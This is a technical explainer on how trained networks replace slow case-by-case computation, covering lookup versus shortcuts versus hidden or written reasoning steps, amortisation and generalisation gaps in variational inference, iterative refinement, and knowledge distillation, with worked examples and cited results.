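# Compressed computation and step-by-step reasoning in trained models

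## Stored answers, compressed procedures and step-by-step work

A trained neural network can often give, in one quick calculation, an answer that a slower method reaches through a long search, an optimisation or a page of written working. A chess network proposes a strong move without exploring the tree of replies. A language model names the product of two small numbers without doing the multiplication on paper. Speed of this kind has several possible causes. The network may have stored the answer. It may have learned a quicker procedure with the same result, or it may still go through the slow procedure's steps, inside its layers where nobody sees them. Anyone who relies on the answer has a stake in which it is, because a stored answer is worthless on a new case and a quick procedure can fail where the slow one would not. (Interpretability researchers also use "compressed computation" for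 networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, as in a toy model from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which is a different matter.)

The unit of work here is the forward pass, which is one run of the input through all the network's layers. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per forward pass, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is. The model can do more computation by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Each token it writes requires another forward pass, and every later pass takes the written results as input.

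### When training pays for itself

Amortisation means doing computation once, during training, that a slower method repeats for every new case. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes how a network can learn to use the structure shared by many similar optimisation problems to predict their solutions, sometimes many orders of magnitude faster than a conventional solver.

Whether this is a bargain depends on how many cases there are. Let C be the one-off cost of training, s the cost of one case by the slow method and f the cost of one case by the trained network. For N cases the slow method costs Ns and the network costs C + Nf. The two are equal at

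$$N = \frac{C}{s - f}$$

and beyond that number the network is cheaper. If f is as large as s, no number of cases repays the training. For a language model that has learned to answer without its written steps, s is mostly the cost of the forward passes that used to write them.

Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *From Mice to Trains*, report timings that show how many graphs a trained neural network must process to make up for its training time. They used Bayesian inference to estimate a model's unknown parameters, and the uncertainty about them, from graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The slow method was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling procedure that starts afresh on every dataset. Training the fast network on 480,000 simulated graphs took 38.85 minutes. It then processed 500 test graphs in 0.92 seconds altogether, while MCMC took 33.43 minutes, or about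 4 seconds a graph. At these speeds, the network breaks even after about 582 graphs. After 500 graphs it was still about five minutes behind, but the next thousand would take it under two seconds, compared with more than an hour for MCMC.

The break-even point varies widely. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) puts it at five datasets or fewer in some comparisons with an older simulation-based method, and at dozens in some comparisons between neural methods. Simulating the training data often accounts for much of C and is easy to leave out of the calculation.

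The formula also counts C only once, but a network trained for one layout of the data may be no use for another. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) raises this problem for the drift diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. Experiments differ in the number and arrangement of their conditions, and training a separate network for each design removes the advantage. With ten designs, C counts ten times, and each design has to reach its own break-even point.

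The formula also assumes that the fast answer is as good as the slow one. In the comparison by Jedhoff and colleagues, this was nearly true. Both methods were well calibrated on the three model parameters, meaning that their stated uncertainty matched how often they were wrong, but only MCMC was well calibrated on the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the parameters account for the data. They had to simplify their problem before MCMC would run on it at all, so no such comparison exists for the original problem. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a general trade-off between MCMC, which is reliably accurate but computationally demanding, and amortised inference, which is nearly instant but has limited reliability on any single dataset. Part of the loss in quality, called the amortisation gap, comes from using the network's single guess instead of the best solution for that case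 within the same family.

### Four ways to reach an answer

We can't tell what the network does in its fast pass from how much computation it uses. A small example that separates the possibilities is finding the sum of 25 numbers, each between 0 and 6, modulo 7, which is the remainder when the sum is divided by 7.

A network could answer by lookup, returning an answer it stored for this exact sequence during training. A full table would need an entry for each of the 7^25 possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10^21 entries. With a million training examples, the chance that a fresh random sequence is among them is less than one in a thousand trillion. Guessing gives the right remainder one time in seven, so a network that does clearly better than that on fresh random sequences is not looking up whole sequences.

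The schoolroom method keeps a running remainder. For the short sequence 3, 5, 6, 2, the remainders are 3, 1 (because 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves 1 when divided by 7), 0 and 2. Starting from zero, 25 numbers take 25 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A network uses hidden steps if it carries out this chain inside its layers or internal states, without writing anything down. A language model uses written steps if it writes each remainder as text before going on to the next number.

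A parallel shortcut reaches the procedure's result on new inputs without going through its intermediate results in order. Numbers can be added in any grouping, so a network can add them in pairs, then add the pairs' remainders in pairs, and so on. For the short sequence, this gives 3 + 5 → 1 and 6 + 2 → 1, then 1 + 1 → 2. Pairing reduces 25 numbers to 13, then 7, 4, 2 and 1, so it takes five levels instead of 25 steps. The network can also take an even shorter route by adding all 25 numbers at once, which gives a total from 0 to 150, and reducing that total modulo 7 a single time. For the short sequence, the total is 16, which leaves a remainder of 2.

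The table compares stored answers, compressed procedures and step-by-step work. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the previous one's result.

| Way | Work on the 25 numbers | Serial depth | What the network must have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Retrieve the answer for the whole sequence | 1 | About 1.3 × 10^21 stored answers |
| Parallel shortcut, grand total | Add everything together, reduce once | 2: one sum, one reduction | The remainder for each total from 0 to 150 |
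| Parallel shortcut, pairwise | Combine neighbours, level by level | 5 | The 49 sums of two remainders, at each level |
| Hidden steps | Update a running remainder inside the network | 25 | The same 49 sums, again in each layer that does a step |
| Written steps | Write a running remainder after each number | 25, spread over 25 or more forward passes | The same 49 sums, once |

The last column explains much of what follows. A network that writes its steps uses the same weights for every step, so practice on the third number also helps with the twentieth. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, each layer has its own weights, so a network with hidden steps has to learn the 49 sums again in each layer that uses them.

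Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) worked out the general theory in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They studied machines with a finite number of states, such as the seven-state modulo-7 counter, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the next input. They define a shortcut as a network that reproduces the machine exactly with a depth that grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut in this sense is a legitimate algorithm, whereas elsewhere in machine learning the word often means a misleading cue that works in training. Transformers of modest width can simulate every such machine with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length, by applying the pairwise trick to whole transitions instead of numbers. For a large class of these machines, including counters, a fixed depth is enough for inputs of any length. A single layer can handle the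 simplest counter, which tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even. Attention, the component that mixes information across positions, adds up the sequence, and the small network after it reduces the sum modulo 2.

Training may not find a shortcut that a network can represent, so Liu and colleagues also trained networks on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, which rules out lookup. They had between 1 and 16 layers, too few to process 100 inputs one per layer. Some attention patterns matched the summing construction, though Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks found the algorithms in their proofs.

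They also found that accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell as the share of ones moved away from the half-and-half mixture used in training, and that it fell on totals that training had rarely or never included. A network that first adds up the ones and then converts the total to odd or even needs to have learned the conversion for that total. When they trained transformers to write out the running state and gave them a bias towards recent text, accuracy stayed perfect on these sequences and on longer ones.

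Large language models also use shortcuts, at least for plain addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, a line that winds round as it advances. They propose that the models add by manipulating the helices for the two inputs, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. The interpretability company Goodfire describes, in *a geometric calculator*, an addition module that solves several smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum modulo 2, 5 and 10, among others, and the results together determine the answer. Neither account includes anything like carrying digits from right to left.

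### Direct and amortised optimisation

Much of the discussion of this subject in AI safety uses a distinction from Beren Millidge, who set it out in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written as part of his work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A direct optimiser meets a new situation and searches for the best response there and then. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game before choosing a move, is the standard example. An amortised optimiser has learned a function from situations to good responses, and it only evaluates that function. Millidge writes the two as

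$$\theta^*_{\text{direct}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(\theta; x)\,\|\,p(x,\theta)\,\right]$$

$$\theta^*_{\text{amortised}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{p(D)}\left[\,L(\theta^*, f_\phi(x))\,\right]$$

Here x is the data, θ the unknown to be inferred, q an approximate distribution over θ, and KL a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the second line, f is the network, φ its weights, D a set of examples with their solutions θ*, and L the penalty for a wrong prediction.

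A commenter on Millidge's post found these formulas confusing, with some reason. The first compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ. This matters less than it seems to, because with x fixed, the joint distribution differs from the distribution of θ given x only by a constant factor, so the best q is the same. But the minimisation is over the parameters of q, so θ is the wrong symbol under the "arg min". The second formula minimises over φ and then calls the result θ. The commenter also asked why a distinction whose classic case is tree search should start from Bayesian inference. They proposed a plainer version, in which one method chooses the output with the lowest loss and the other evaluates a function whose weights were fixed by an earlier minimisation.

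*Meta Optimal Transport* (2022), which takes its set-up from Amos's tutorial, has formulas that meet all of this. With J(y; x) for the cost of answer y in case x, they become

$$\text{direct:}\quad y^*(x) = \arg\min_{y}\, J(y; x)$$

$$\text{amortised:}\quad \hat{y}(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,J(f_\phi(x); x)\,\right]$$

The direct method runs a separate minimisation for every x, while the amortised method runs a single minimisation over the weights before any question arrives. Training on J itself requires only a way to score a proposed answer, not solved examples, although Millidge calls a dataset of solutions the key challenge for amortised methods.

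Another commenter there gave an example from language models. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network that scores answers. The developer can optimise directly by generating many answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score, or train the language model against the same scores until a single generation tends to do well. Both methods have the same objective and differ only in when the computation is done.

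The more important objection here concerns what happens inside f. Millidge thinks current networks would struggle to run a powerful search within a forward pass, because the pass has a fixed length and no loops. A commenter called this overconfident, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a search needs, that the space of feed-forward networks (those without loops) is very large, and that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest that something close to search happens somewhere in the pass. The reply was that training on such a scale could produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed but involve no search, so behaviour alone is not enough to identify the mechanism.

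The reply is right about behaviour, but it does not support the stronger claim, because the definition places no restriction on f. By the formula, a function that runs a few rounds of an optimisation in its successive layers is as much an amortised optimiser as a table is. Millidge allows for this when he mentions that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, possibly through an internal procedure like gradient descent. He also regards chain of thought as a very basic form of direct optimisation. So "amortised" means that training produced the function, whether it works by lookup, shortcut or hidden steps.

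Working systems mix the two. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post from April 2023, notes that each can help the other. In AlphaGo, the Go program, learned judgement guides the search, and a search can in turn produce better training examples for the network.

### Why "compressed or stepwise" has no yes-or-no answer

Stored answers, compressed procedures and step-by-step work overlap in the counting example. Pairwise addition skips the running remainders but still has five levels that must happen in order. Written steps can also use lookup, since each remainder can come from a stored table of 49 sums. Lookup can in turn include a shortcut, depending on what the network looks up. A table for whole sequences has 1.3 × 10^21 entries. If the network first discards the order and keeps only how many of each number there are, the table needs 736,281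 entries, and if it keeps only the grand total, the table needs 151.

Trained networks also fall in between. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) had language models work out the final order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. They listed in advance the algorithms a transformer might use and the internal patterns each would produce. They found no evidence of the algorithm that goes through the rearrangements from left to right, or of the one that does everything within a fixed number of layers.

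Some of their models grouped the rearrangements hierarchically, so that each layer doubled the stretch of input that a position had taken in. Others first worked out whether the final order was an even or an odd number of swaps away from the start, which takes only a simple count and a few layers, and then found the rest by grouping. These models combined a parallel shortcut of the grand-total kind with a layered pairwise computation to produce a single answer. The mechanism a model ended up with varied a good deal by chance and sometimes made a large difference to its accuracy on long sequences.

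A usable question therefore has to specify the intermediate result. For the 25 numbers, one can ask whether the remainder after the twelfth appears anywhere in the network, and whether the answer depends on it. Computing a running sum requires that remainder, but pairwise addition from the left skips it by going from the first eight numbers straight to the first sixteen, and computing a grand total doesn't use it either.

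## Training a network to replace case-by-case inference

Replacing a slow method with a fast network takes three stages: state the problem that each case poses, solve cases one at a time, and fit a single function that goes straight from a case to its solution. Square roots show all of this on a small scale. The problem is to find, for a given x, the positive number y whose square is x. Newton's method solves it case by case. It starts from any positive guess and repeatedly replaces the guess with the average of y and x/y:

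$$y \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\left(y + \frac{x}{y}\right)$$

The fast replacement can be as simple as a straight line. Fitting a line to the square roots of many numbers between 1 and 4, with its two weights chosen to make the largest error as small as possible, gives 0.7083 + x/3. This stays within 0.042 of the true root over that range. At x = 100, however, the line gives 34.0, while the true root is 10. The fit did not constrain the line's error at 100, and the calculation does not check whether the square of its result is close to 100.

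Newton's method has such a check, because every round uses x again. From the line's guess of 34.0, it gives 18.5, 11.9, 10.2 and 10.0. Starting from 1 would take five rounds, only one more. The guess helps much more for x between 1 and 4, where one round reduces the largest error from 0.042 to below 0.001.

### The variational bound

Bayesian inference can go through the same stages. Let x be an observation, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and let z be the unknown quantities behind it, such as the digit's shape and slant. A model gives the joint probability p(x, z), and the aim is to find the posterior p(z|x), the distribution of the unknowns once x is known. Computing it exactly requires summing p(x, z) over every possible z, which is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Variational inference instead looks for the closest match to the posterior within a family of manageable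 distributions, often bell curves in which the unknowns are independent.

Nobody can directly measure the distance to a posterior they don't have, but an identity gets round this:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\right]}_{\mathcal{L}[q]} + \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(z)\,\|\,p(z\,|\,x)\,\right]$$

The left side does not depend on q, and the KL term, the distance from q to the posterior, is never negative. So L[q] never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Any change to q that raises the bound reduces the KL term by the same amount.

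The case-by-case method keeps a set of numbers λ for each x, here the mean and spread of each bell curve, and improves them by gradient ascent, λ ← λ + α∇L, with step size α. The amortised method computes λ with an encoder network f, and adjusts its weights φ to raise the average bound over the whole training set. Since the bound measures how good the encoder's λ is, training doesn't require cases where the best λ is already known. In a variational autoencoder, a second network, the decoder, supplies the model by turning z back into an image. The two networks are trained together on the same bound.

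### The approximation gap and the amortisation gap

Unless q is exactly the posterior, the bound falls short of log p(x). Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall using q*, the best member of the family for that particular x:

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

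The approximation gap is the error that comes from restricting answers to the family, so it remains even with a perfect case-by-case search. The encoder adds further error, called the amortisation gap. In the square-root example, any number is a permissible answer, so there is no approximation gap and the whole error of up to 0.042 comes from amortisation.

Both gaps appear when approximating a posterior over two unknowns that each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Independent bell curves can't represent the correlation, and the best pair has a KL of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a shortfall of one nat means a probability too low by a factor of about 2.7.) If the encoder finds this best pair except that it places one mean 0.6 too high, the error adds 0.6²/(2 × 0.36), or 0.50 nats. The total shortfall is 1.01 nats,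 and a richer family would remove only the 0.51 nats that come from the missing correlation.

Measuring the gaps in a real model is laborious, because neither log p(x) nor q* is available exactly. For log p(x), Cremer and colleagues computed two lower bounds by sampling and took the higher one. For q*, they ignored the encoder and optimised each image separately, starting from the prior (the distribution of z before anyone has seen x) and continuing until progress stopped. They did this for 1,000 training images each from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. For a simplified version of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, they could afford only 100. An optimiser that stops short of the best q makes the family look worse and the encoder look better, so the amortisation gaps may be somewhat too low. With independent bell curves they found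 these values, in nats:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The encoder accounted for a larger share of the loss on harder images. A more flexible family of approximate posteriors cut the approximation gap on CIFAR-10 to 1.60 nats, but the amortisation gap rose to 42.12. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

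When the encoder is very weak, a richer family of distributions can help mainly by adding encoder capacity. Cremer and colleagues froze a trained MNIST decoder and fitted new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortisation gap was 43.22 nats with independent bell curves and 12.86 with a flow, which bends a simple distribution into shape through a series of learned transformations. The approximation gap was already under 2 nats with the bell curves, so the flow's flexibility could explain little of this improvement. Training sets the flow's parameters across the whole dataset, so they add to the encoder's capacity. Someone who sees results improve with a richer family may therefore mistakenly attribute the improvement to a smaller approximation gap.

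An autoencoder's decoder trains alongside its encoder, so it can learn a model whose posteriors suit the approximating family. Decoders with zero, two and four hidden layers had approximation gaps of 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats. A fixed scientific simulator can't adapt in this way, so a family that leaves a small gap in an autoencoder may leave a much larger one with a simulator.

### The generalisation gap on unseen cases

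An encoder can do worse on new images than on the ones it was fitted to. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) define this shortfall in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* as the difference between the bound with the best q for each case and the bound with the encoder's q, both measured on new data. This difference would also include any amortisation gap left over from training, so they assume an encoder powerful enough to have no such gap on its training data.

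Based on this assumption, they freeze the decoder, retrain the encoder on the test images, and measure how much the bound improves. This is only a diagnostic, since a working system doesn't have its test images in advance. On MNIST, an ordinary variational autoencoder got worse on test images as training went on, but the same decoders got only marginally worse when the encoder was retrained. Most of the overfitting was therefore in the encoder.

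Overfitting complicates the advice to use a larger encoder. On held-out Fashion-MNIST images, Cremer and colleagues compared a model that had a larger encoder with one that had a flow. The two models accounted for the images about equally well, but the bound was significantly lower with the larger encoder because it had overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) goes further and treats restricting the encoder's capacity as a way to keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. A developer who looks only at training data will therefore choose a larger encoder than one who looks at new cases.

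Zhang and colleagues keep the encoder the same size and train it on more images. A trained decoder can generate an unlimited number of images, so they continue the encoder's training on an equal mixture of real and generated ones. They measure the result in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits per pixel value that a compression program built on the model would use for a new image. The score fell from 0.200 to 0.187 on black-and-white MNIST and from 4.592 to 4.572 on CIFAR-10. Training on generated images alone worked less well than training on the mixture, because even a good decoder's images differ from real ones.

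Optimising separately for each new image also closes the gap, but it takes longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the original encoder needed seven further gradient steps on each MNIST image and eight on each CIFAR-10 image to match the compression that their retrained encoder achieved in one pass. These steps added 117 per cent to the compression time for MNIST and 46 per cent for CIFAR-10.

All of these test images came from the same source as the training images. The generated images also imitate that source, so training an encoder on them does not prepare it for a case like x = 100.

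### Refining the network's guess

A hybrid method takes the network's guess as a starting point and then improves it on the case at hand, as Newton's method did from 34.0. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) lists this among the ways to reduce the amortisation gap. Ordinary gradient ascent can do the improving, but training can also produce the rule for improvement. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, feed a network the current guess λ and the gradient of the bound at that guess, and the network returns the next guess:

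$$\lambda_{t+1} = f_\phi\left(\nabla_\lambda \mathcal{L}(x, \lambda_t),\ \lambda_t\right)$$

The gradient indicates how the current guess falls short for this particular x, information that a one-pass encoder never receives. Under certain assumptions, a standard encoder is the special case of this method that stops after one round.

On held-out MNIST images, the learned rule reached better values of the bound in fewer rounds than conventional optimisers did. It remained stable for hundreds of rounds, though it was trained with only 16. Marino and colleagues also trained complete models with each kind of inference, using the same decoder architecture. The negative log-likelihood on MNIST, where lower is better, fell slightly, from 84.14 nats with a one-pass encoder to 83.84 with refinement. On a large collection of text, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts words, fell substantially,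 from 323 to 285. Both gains, however, were measured on data that resembled the training data.

Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, a later paper with the same main title, tried refinement on unfamiliar data as well. Each case in their experiments is a whole classification task, with scrambled images, rearranged labels and a new image to classify. A transformer receives its current prediction and a fresh batch of labelled examples, and returns a revised prediction. The percentage of errors on new tasks was as follows:

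| Trained on | Tested on | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 24.9 | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| Clothing | Digits | 29.1 | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 22.8 | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| Digits | Clothing | 31.9 | 26.1 | 24.2 |

More rounds helped in every row, but they did not reliably reduce the penalty for training on a different kind of image from the test. Between one round and ten, that penalty shrank from 9.1 to 6.4 percentage points in tests on clothing but grew from 4.2 to 6.0 in tests on digits. Each round also adds new labelled examples, so some of the improvement may come from more data rather than from refinement.

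Further rounds don't always help. In one of their tasks, the network puts 20 variables in causal order. When the relationships between the variables were nonlinear and had different parameters from those in training, the error rate fell from 0.51 after one round to 0.33 after five, then rose to 0.61 after ten. A learned rule can fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on, whereas Newton's rule for square roots is correct for any positive x.

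### Inference without an encoder

In *Brain-like variational inference*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) built a variational autoencoder that drops the encoder and keeps only the iterations. Its decoder reconstructs the image from the current guess, and the reconstruction error drives the next change to the guess, by a rule they derived from the bound. They trained it on ordinary MNIST digits and compared it with a one-pass model and two hybrids, one of them the method of Marino and colleagues.

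The test images included digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, handwritten letters, and characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets. The model without an encoder reconstructed them all more accurately than the other models did. Its internal codes also gave the best classification of the rotated digits and the handwritten letters. On small greyscale photographs, its reconstructions kept improving as it ran for longer, while those of the hybrids soon levelled off or diverged. The learned refinement of Marino and colleagues got worse as the digits were rotated further from upright, and one version became unstable when it ran for more rounds than in training.

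Generalisation did not improve steadily as amortisation decreased, and the results depended on what the codes were used for. The one-pass model reconstructed rotated digits much worse than the iterative model did, but a classifier using the one-pass codes stayed accurate at every angle and beat both hybrids. A code can be good enough to tell a 3 from an 8 and still describe the image poorly. In a separate comparison on ordinary, upright MNIST digits, the one-pass model had the better classification accuracy, at 97.89 per cent against 96.46.

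The models also differed in the features they learned. The fully iterative model's features resemble small oriented edges, while the one-pass model's resemble whole digits or pieces of them. Edges can be recombined into a letter or a photograph far more easily than pieces of digits can. Vafaii and colleagues suggest that these features contribute to the result, so some of the advantage may come from the decoder that iterative training produces. Comparing inference methods on one frozen decoder, as Cremer and colleagues did with their weak encoders, would help separate the decoder's effect from that of the inference method.

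The iterative model is slower than an encoder. On patches of natural images, with linear decoders, three versions of the model took between 69 and 95 iterations to settle, while an encoder needs a single pass. The slowdown in seconds is less than those numbers suggest, because one iteration with a linear decoder takes less computation than a pass through a deep encoder. Training time and memory also grow roughly in proportion to the number of iterations.

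### Reuse of inferences in people

Neuroscientists have traditionally modelled perception as iterative inference, which fits the brain's feedback connections. But people also seem to reuse work from one inference in the next. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked participants a complex question about probabilities, sometimes after a simpler question whose answer formed part of the complex one. Participants answered the complex question faster when the simpler one had come first, and their answers to the simpler question predicted their answers to the complex one.

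Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2018), in *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, asked participants two questions in a row about which objects a natural scene was likely to contain. The first question either named a whole category of objects or spelled out some examples from it, a difference in wording known to shift people's estimates. Someone who works out each answer from scratch should give the same second answer after either wording. Participants' second answers shifted with the wording of the first question, but only when the two questions were related. When the researchers added a distracting mental load, the results suggested that people carry over a summary of the earlier inference rather than the full set of possibilities they had considered.

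This is reuse on a much smaller scale than an encoder's. It is more like keeping a partial result from one question to the next within a single session than like fitting a function to thousands of cases. It carries a similar risk, though, because a bias in the first inference passes into the second.

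## Distilling a costly teacher into a fast network

A variational encoder can learn without solved examples because the bound scores any answer it proposes. Many slow methods provide no such score. For example, judging a chess move requires working out how the opponent can respond, which takes the same search that a fast network should replace. Distillation avoids the need for a score by running the slow method, called the teacher, on many cases, recording its outputs, and training a network, called the student, to reproduce them.

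Anyone who distils a model has to choose a teacher, a set of cases and a target. The teacher can be a larger network, a search program, or an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. The cases can be the teacher's own training data or new, unlabelled ones, since the teacher supplies the labels. The target can be the teacher's single best answer (a hard label), its probabilities for all possible answers, or a numerical value such as the chance of winning. After training, it is important to measure how often the student is right on new cases and how often it gives the same answer as its teacher.

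### Softened probabilities

A hard label throws away most of what a classifier has computed. Suppose a teacher gives a picture probabilities of 0.95 for "car", 0.04 for "lorry" and 0.01 for "carrot". The hard label is just "car". The probabilities also show that the teacher finds "lorry" four times as likely as "carrot", and ratios like this one, over many pictures, carry a good deal of information about how the teacher generalises. But a difference between 0.04 and 0.01 has little effect on training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, therefore soften the probabilities with a temperature T:

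$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z is the network's raw score for each class, called a logit, and T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. Raising T from 1 to 3 takes the cube root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The cube roots of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 are 0.983, 0.342 and 0.215, which rescale to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives the same values for this example. The order of the classes stays the same, but the wrong ones now have 36 per cent of the probability instead of 5.

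The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 for use. If the true labels y are available, they can go into the loss as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,H\!\left(y, q^{(1)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,T^2\,H\!\left(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\right)$$

H is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small α. The gradients from the softened targets shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when T changes.

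At a very high temperature T, the gradient of the second cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit z_i is close to (z_i − v_i)/(NT²), where v_i is the teacher's logit, N is the number of classes, and both sets of logits average zero. The student is then trained to match the teacher's logits. At lower temperatures, classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability have little effect on training, which helps when the student is too small to copy everything. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, while with 300 or more, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well.

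On MNIST, a large teacher network made 67 test errors. A smaller student network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's softened outputs. The teacher had been trained on shifted images and the student had not, so the outputs passed on some of the benefit of that training. In another run, the student's training data contained no 3s. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 test 3s, but only 14 after Hinton and colleagues raised a single number, its built-in bias toward answering "3". They chose the adjustment by looking at test performance, so 14 is an optimistic figure, but the teacher's outputs for other digits already contained most of what the student needed to recognise a 3.

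The method also works with an ensemble as the teacher. Ten speech-recognition networks together classified 61.1 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly, against 58.9 per cent for one network trained normally. A student the same size as that one network reached 60.8 per cent, keeping most of the gain with a tenth of the ensemble's computation.

### Accuracy without agreement

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that the student often does not copy its teacher. They distinguish fidelity, the match between the two models' predictions, from accuracy on new data. They measure fidelity by the share of cases on which both models rank the same class first and by the average KL divergence between their probabilities.

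In an easy case, the teacher was a small network trained on only 200 MNIST digits, and it was right about 85 per cent of the time. A student of the same design, trained on hundreds of thousands of images, gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99 per cent of test images. With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement on test images stayed below 80 per cent, even though the student again had the same design as its teacher and so could have matched it perfectly.

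Some of these students were more accurate than their teachers, which is only possible if they disagree with them. If a teacher is right on 80 images out of 100, a student that copies it perfectly also scores 80, but a student that disagrees on 20 images can score anything from 60 to 100, depending on whether it disagrees where the teacher is right or where the teacher is wrong. With more distillation data, the CIFAR-100 student agreed more with its teacher but became less accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and therefore much better than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

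Agreement needs a baseline, because two accurate models agree on many cases however they were trained. Models that are right 75 and 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 70 per cent of cases. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student on a different, independently trained teacher and checked how well it matched the first teacher. It often did so nearly as well as the student trained to copy that teacher.

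They traced the poor copying mainly to optimisation. Larger students and other architectures made little difference, and more varied data helped only slightly. Many students failed to match their teachers even on the training images. In one experiment, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on 79 per cent of those images after the usual training, and on 83 per cent after training more than sixteen times as long. Agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent when the student's starting weights were a blend containing at least 37.5 per cent of the teacher's final weights, but not when the blend contained 25 per cent or less. The teacher's own weights would have made the student a perfect copy, but gradient descent from an ordinary start settled on a different solution.

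Language models show a similar pattern. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's performance and how closely its responses resemble the teacher's. The teacher still matters, since adding heavy random noise to its logits cut one student's score from 55.87 to 5.85 per cent.

A student's fidelity to its teacher matters if the student should inherit more than accuracy. Among the students that Stanton and colleagues distilled from ensembles, the most faithful one was not always the most accurate, but it always had the best-calibrated probabilities. Even a student that agreed perfectly with its teacher might work in a different way.

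### When a teacher is worth its cost

A text already contains the right answer to every next-word prediction, so a developer can always train a small language model without a teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared the two routes using models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They count the computation for distillation roughly as

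$$3F_S D_S + F_T D_S + 3F_T D_T$$

where F is the cost of one forward pass per token, D is the number of training tokens, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher to produce the targets, and training the teacher. Training costs about three times as much as a forward pass because it also has to compute gradients. With a teacher ten times as expensive to run as its student, producing the targets costs over three times as much as training the student on them.

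When a teacher was trained for only one student, ordinary training always gave a better model than distillation for the same total computation, including the teacher's training. Distillation can do better when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, but only up to a certain amount of data or computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that point ordinary training catches up, because with enough text it finds the best model of that size, while the distilled student is still limited by its teacher.

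A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student. As the teacher improved, the students' predictions moved further from the teacher's, and eventually the students got worse. Earlier work had attributed this to the difference in size between teacher and student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data matter only through how well it predicts text, and that the decline starts when the teacher is too far ahead of what the student could learn by itself. Unlike Hinton and colleagues, they got their best students at a temperature of 1. This may be because the next word in a text is usually uncertain, so the teacher's probabilities are already fairly soft.

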